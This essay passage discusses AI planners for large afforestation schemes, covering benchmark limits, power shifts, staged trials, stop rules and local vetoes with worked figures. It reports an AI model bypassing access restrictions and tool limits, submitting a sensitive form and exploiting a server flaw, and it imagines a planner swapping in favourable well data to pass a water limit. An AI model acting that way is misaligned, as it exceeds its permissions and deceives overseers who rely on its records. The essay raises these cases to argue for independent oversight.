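A high score on such an index is therefore weak evidence that a model could plan a forest. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks often use only tasks that are easy to grade. A plantation can take decades to judge. But the tests covered only office work at a single research group. The weakness also may not last, since the researcher who ran an earlier version, in which AI failed every task, expected that to change by the end of the decade. The results are a reason to have people review current agents' plans, but they are little evidence of how a far more capable planner would perform.

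Greater ability will not necessarily stop an AI planner from taking actions that nobody intended. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which the company's model, Claude, took such actions. It worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its web-fetching tool. In other cases it submitted a sensitive form on a real website and exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server. Anthropic reports that the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

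An AI agent that writes an optimization program and chooses its data can get around a constraint that the program itself could not break. If a water limit stood in the way of a planting target, the agent could substitute an older, more favourable well record, and the plan would satisfy the limit on paper. Anthropic did not observe this. None of the four kinds of behaviour it describes concerns land, and it gives examples without saying how often they occur. Officials have also distorted records to meet targets, so it is sensible to keep any planner, human or AI, from controlling the readings used to test its plan.

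### Who gains power

A government needs surveyors, clerks and inspectors to plan every field in a region. AI could do much of their work, which would increase the capacity for administrative ordering, one of Scott's four conditions for catastrophe. AI could increase this capacity even if it planned imperfectly. A reader commenting on the Cosmos Institute's essay argued that a state with machine vision, sensors and language models could attempt far more ambitious planning than before and do significant damage.

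Speed adds to the danger because trees take just as long to reveal a mistake however quickly someone plants them. If planters cover r hectares a year and the first warning comes after T years, they will have planted

r × T

hectares by then. At 50,000 hectares a year and a warning after fifteen and a half years, that is 775,000 hectares. If an authority trusts its AI planner enough to skip local surveys and plant twice as fast, it will have planted 1.55 million hectares before the same warning arrives.

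AI could also strengthen the position of local people. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb replies to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig that headquarters often holds the knowledge that is hard to write down, in skills such as marketing and managing supplies. If AI makes those skills available to everyone, a local business may no longer need the headquarters. Similarly, residents could ask an AI assistant to translate a planting plan, recalculate its water budget and find the figure that put their land on the priority list, which until recently would have required a hydrologist willing to help them.

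This depends on who has access to AI and data. Goldfarb's figures on the speed of AI adoption are mostly American, and a herder in northern Senegal may lack both a good internet connection and a model that works well in Pulaar. Governments also hold many of the records, and an AI assistant can't analyse the ones they withhold. The forest department of Himachal Pradesh, for example, normally withholds its planting budgets.

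Better analysis also does little for people who cannot safely use it, like the Soviet scientists who risked their jobs by objecting. Affordable analysis could help residents a great deal if they have courts, elections or a right to refuse, but without any of these, AI is more likely to strengthen the government.

### Safeguards and their costs

An agency can limit the damage from a bad plan by planting in stages. It plants a small share of the land, waits for the results, and continues only if they are good. The cost is delay, which can be serious where soil is blowing away. If a trial gives a clear answer, waiting is worthwhile when

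p × L > (1 − p) × w × D

where p is the chance that the plan is bad, L the loss per hectare from carrying out a bad plan, w the years of waiting, and D the loss per hectare from each year's delay of a good one.

Suppose p is 30 percent and L is $2,000. The table shows the longest wait that would be worth its cost.

| Yearly loss from delay (per hectare) | Longest worthwhile wait |
|---|---|
| $25 | 34 years |
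| $50 | 17 years |
| $100 | 9 years |
| $200 | 4 years |

A trial that takes fifteen and a half years is barely worth waiting for at $50 and not worth it at $100. An AI planner could shorten the wait, for example by getting an answer in five years from older stands nearby. The agency can also lower the cost of delay with easily reversed measures, such as resting pasture or protecting shoots that grow from living stumps.

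The result depends heavily on p, the chance of failure. If the planner puts p at 10 percent, the longest worthwhile wait at $50 drops from 17 years to about four. A planner that is too confident in its own plan will therefore advise against testing it, so someone other than the planner should estimate p.

Stop rules halt planting when the water table falls too far below what the weather explains. They can also halt it needlessly. If a model's errors are normally distributed and an alarm is set at two standard deviations, a harmless plantation has about a 2.3 percent chance of a false alarm each year. Over 30 years the chance of at least one is

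1 − 0.977³⁰ ≈ 50%

Requiring two bad readings in a row would cut this to about 1.5 percent if errors were independent from year to year. But a model often makes the same error two years running, so the improvement would be smaller. Waiting the extra year would also let the water table at the example site fall another 0.2 metres.

Stopping new planting does nothing about the trees already in the ground. An agency that has planted every year until the first alarm will own many young stands whose water use is still rising. To bring the example plantation's use down from 470 millimetres to the 450 that the rain supplies, it would have to return a third of the land to grass:

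470a + 410(1 − a) ≤ 450, so a ≤ 2/3

where a is the share of land left under trees. This assumes that the remaining trees do not spread their roots and take the water saved. The agency would lose roughly a third of the stored carbon, so it should set aside money for thinning from the start and avoid selling all the carbon credits in advance. A separate body should read the wells and have the power to stop the work, with no way for the AI planner to alter its records.

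Using different methods in different districts prevents one mistake from spreading everywhere, and it teaches planners things that nobody could have known beforehand. However, some districts get a method that looks worse. If the preferred method is expected to store 5 tonnes of carbon per hectare and the alternatives 4.5, using the alternatives in half the districts lowers the expected total by 5 percent. Residents of those districts may reasonably ask for compensation. Separate teams should also design some of the methods, because ten plans from one AI model could contain the same mistake.

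A local veto gives residents the power that landowners had on the Great Plains. It works badly for a project that needs every piece of land. If a continuous belt crosses 20 villages and each has a 95 percent chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them agree is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

If better terms raised each village's chance of signing to 99 percent, the chance that all of them sign would rise to 82 percent, though a village that knew it was the last to sign could demand a very high price. Separate plots avoid this problem because one refusal removes only one plot.

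The harder cases are refusals that harm somebody else. A village that rejects a tree belt may leave its neighbour exposed to moving sand, and a village council dominated by landowners may veto trees that its poorer gum collectors want. An agency could let an independent panel override a veto when neighbours face serious harm, but each exception would weaken the veto for the people it is meant to protect.
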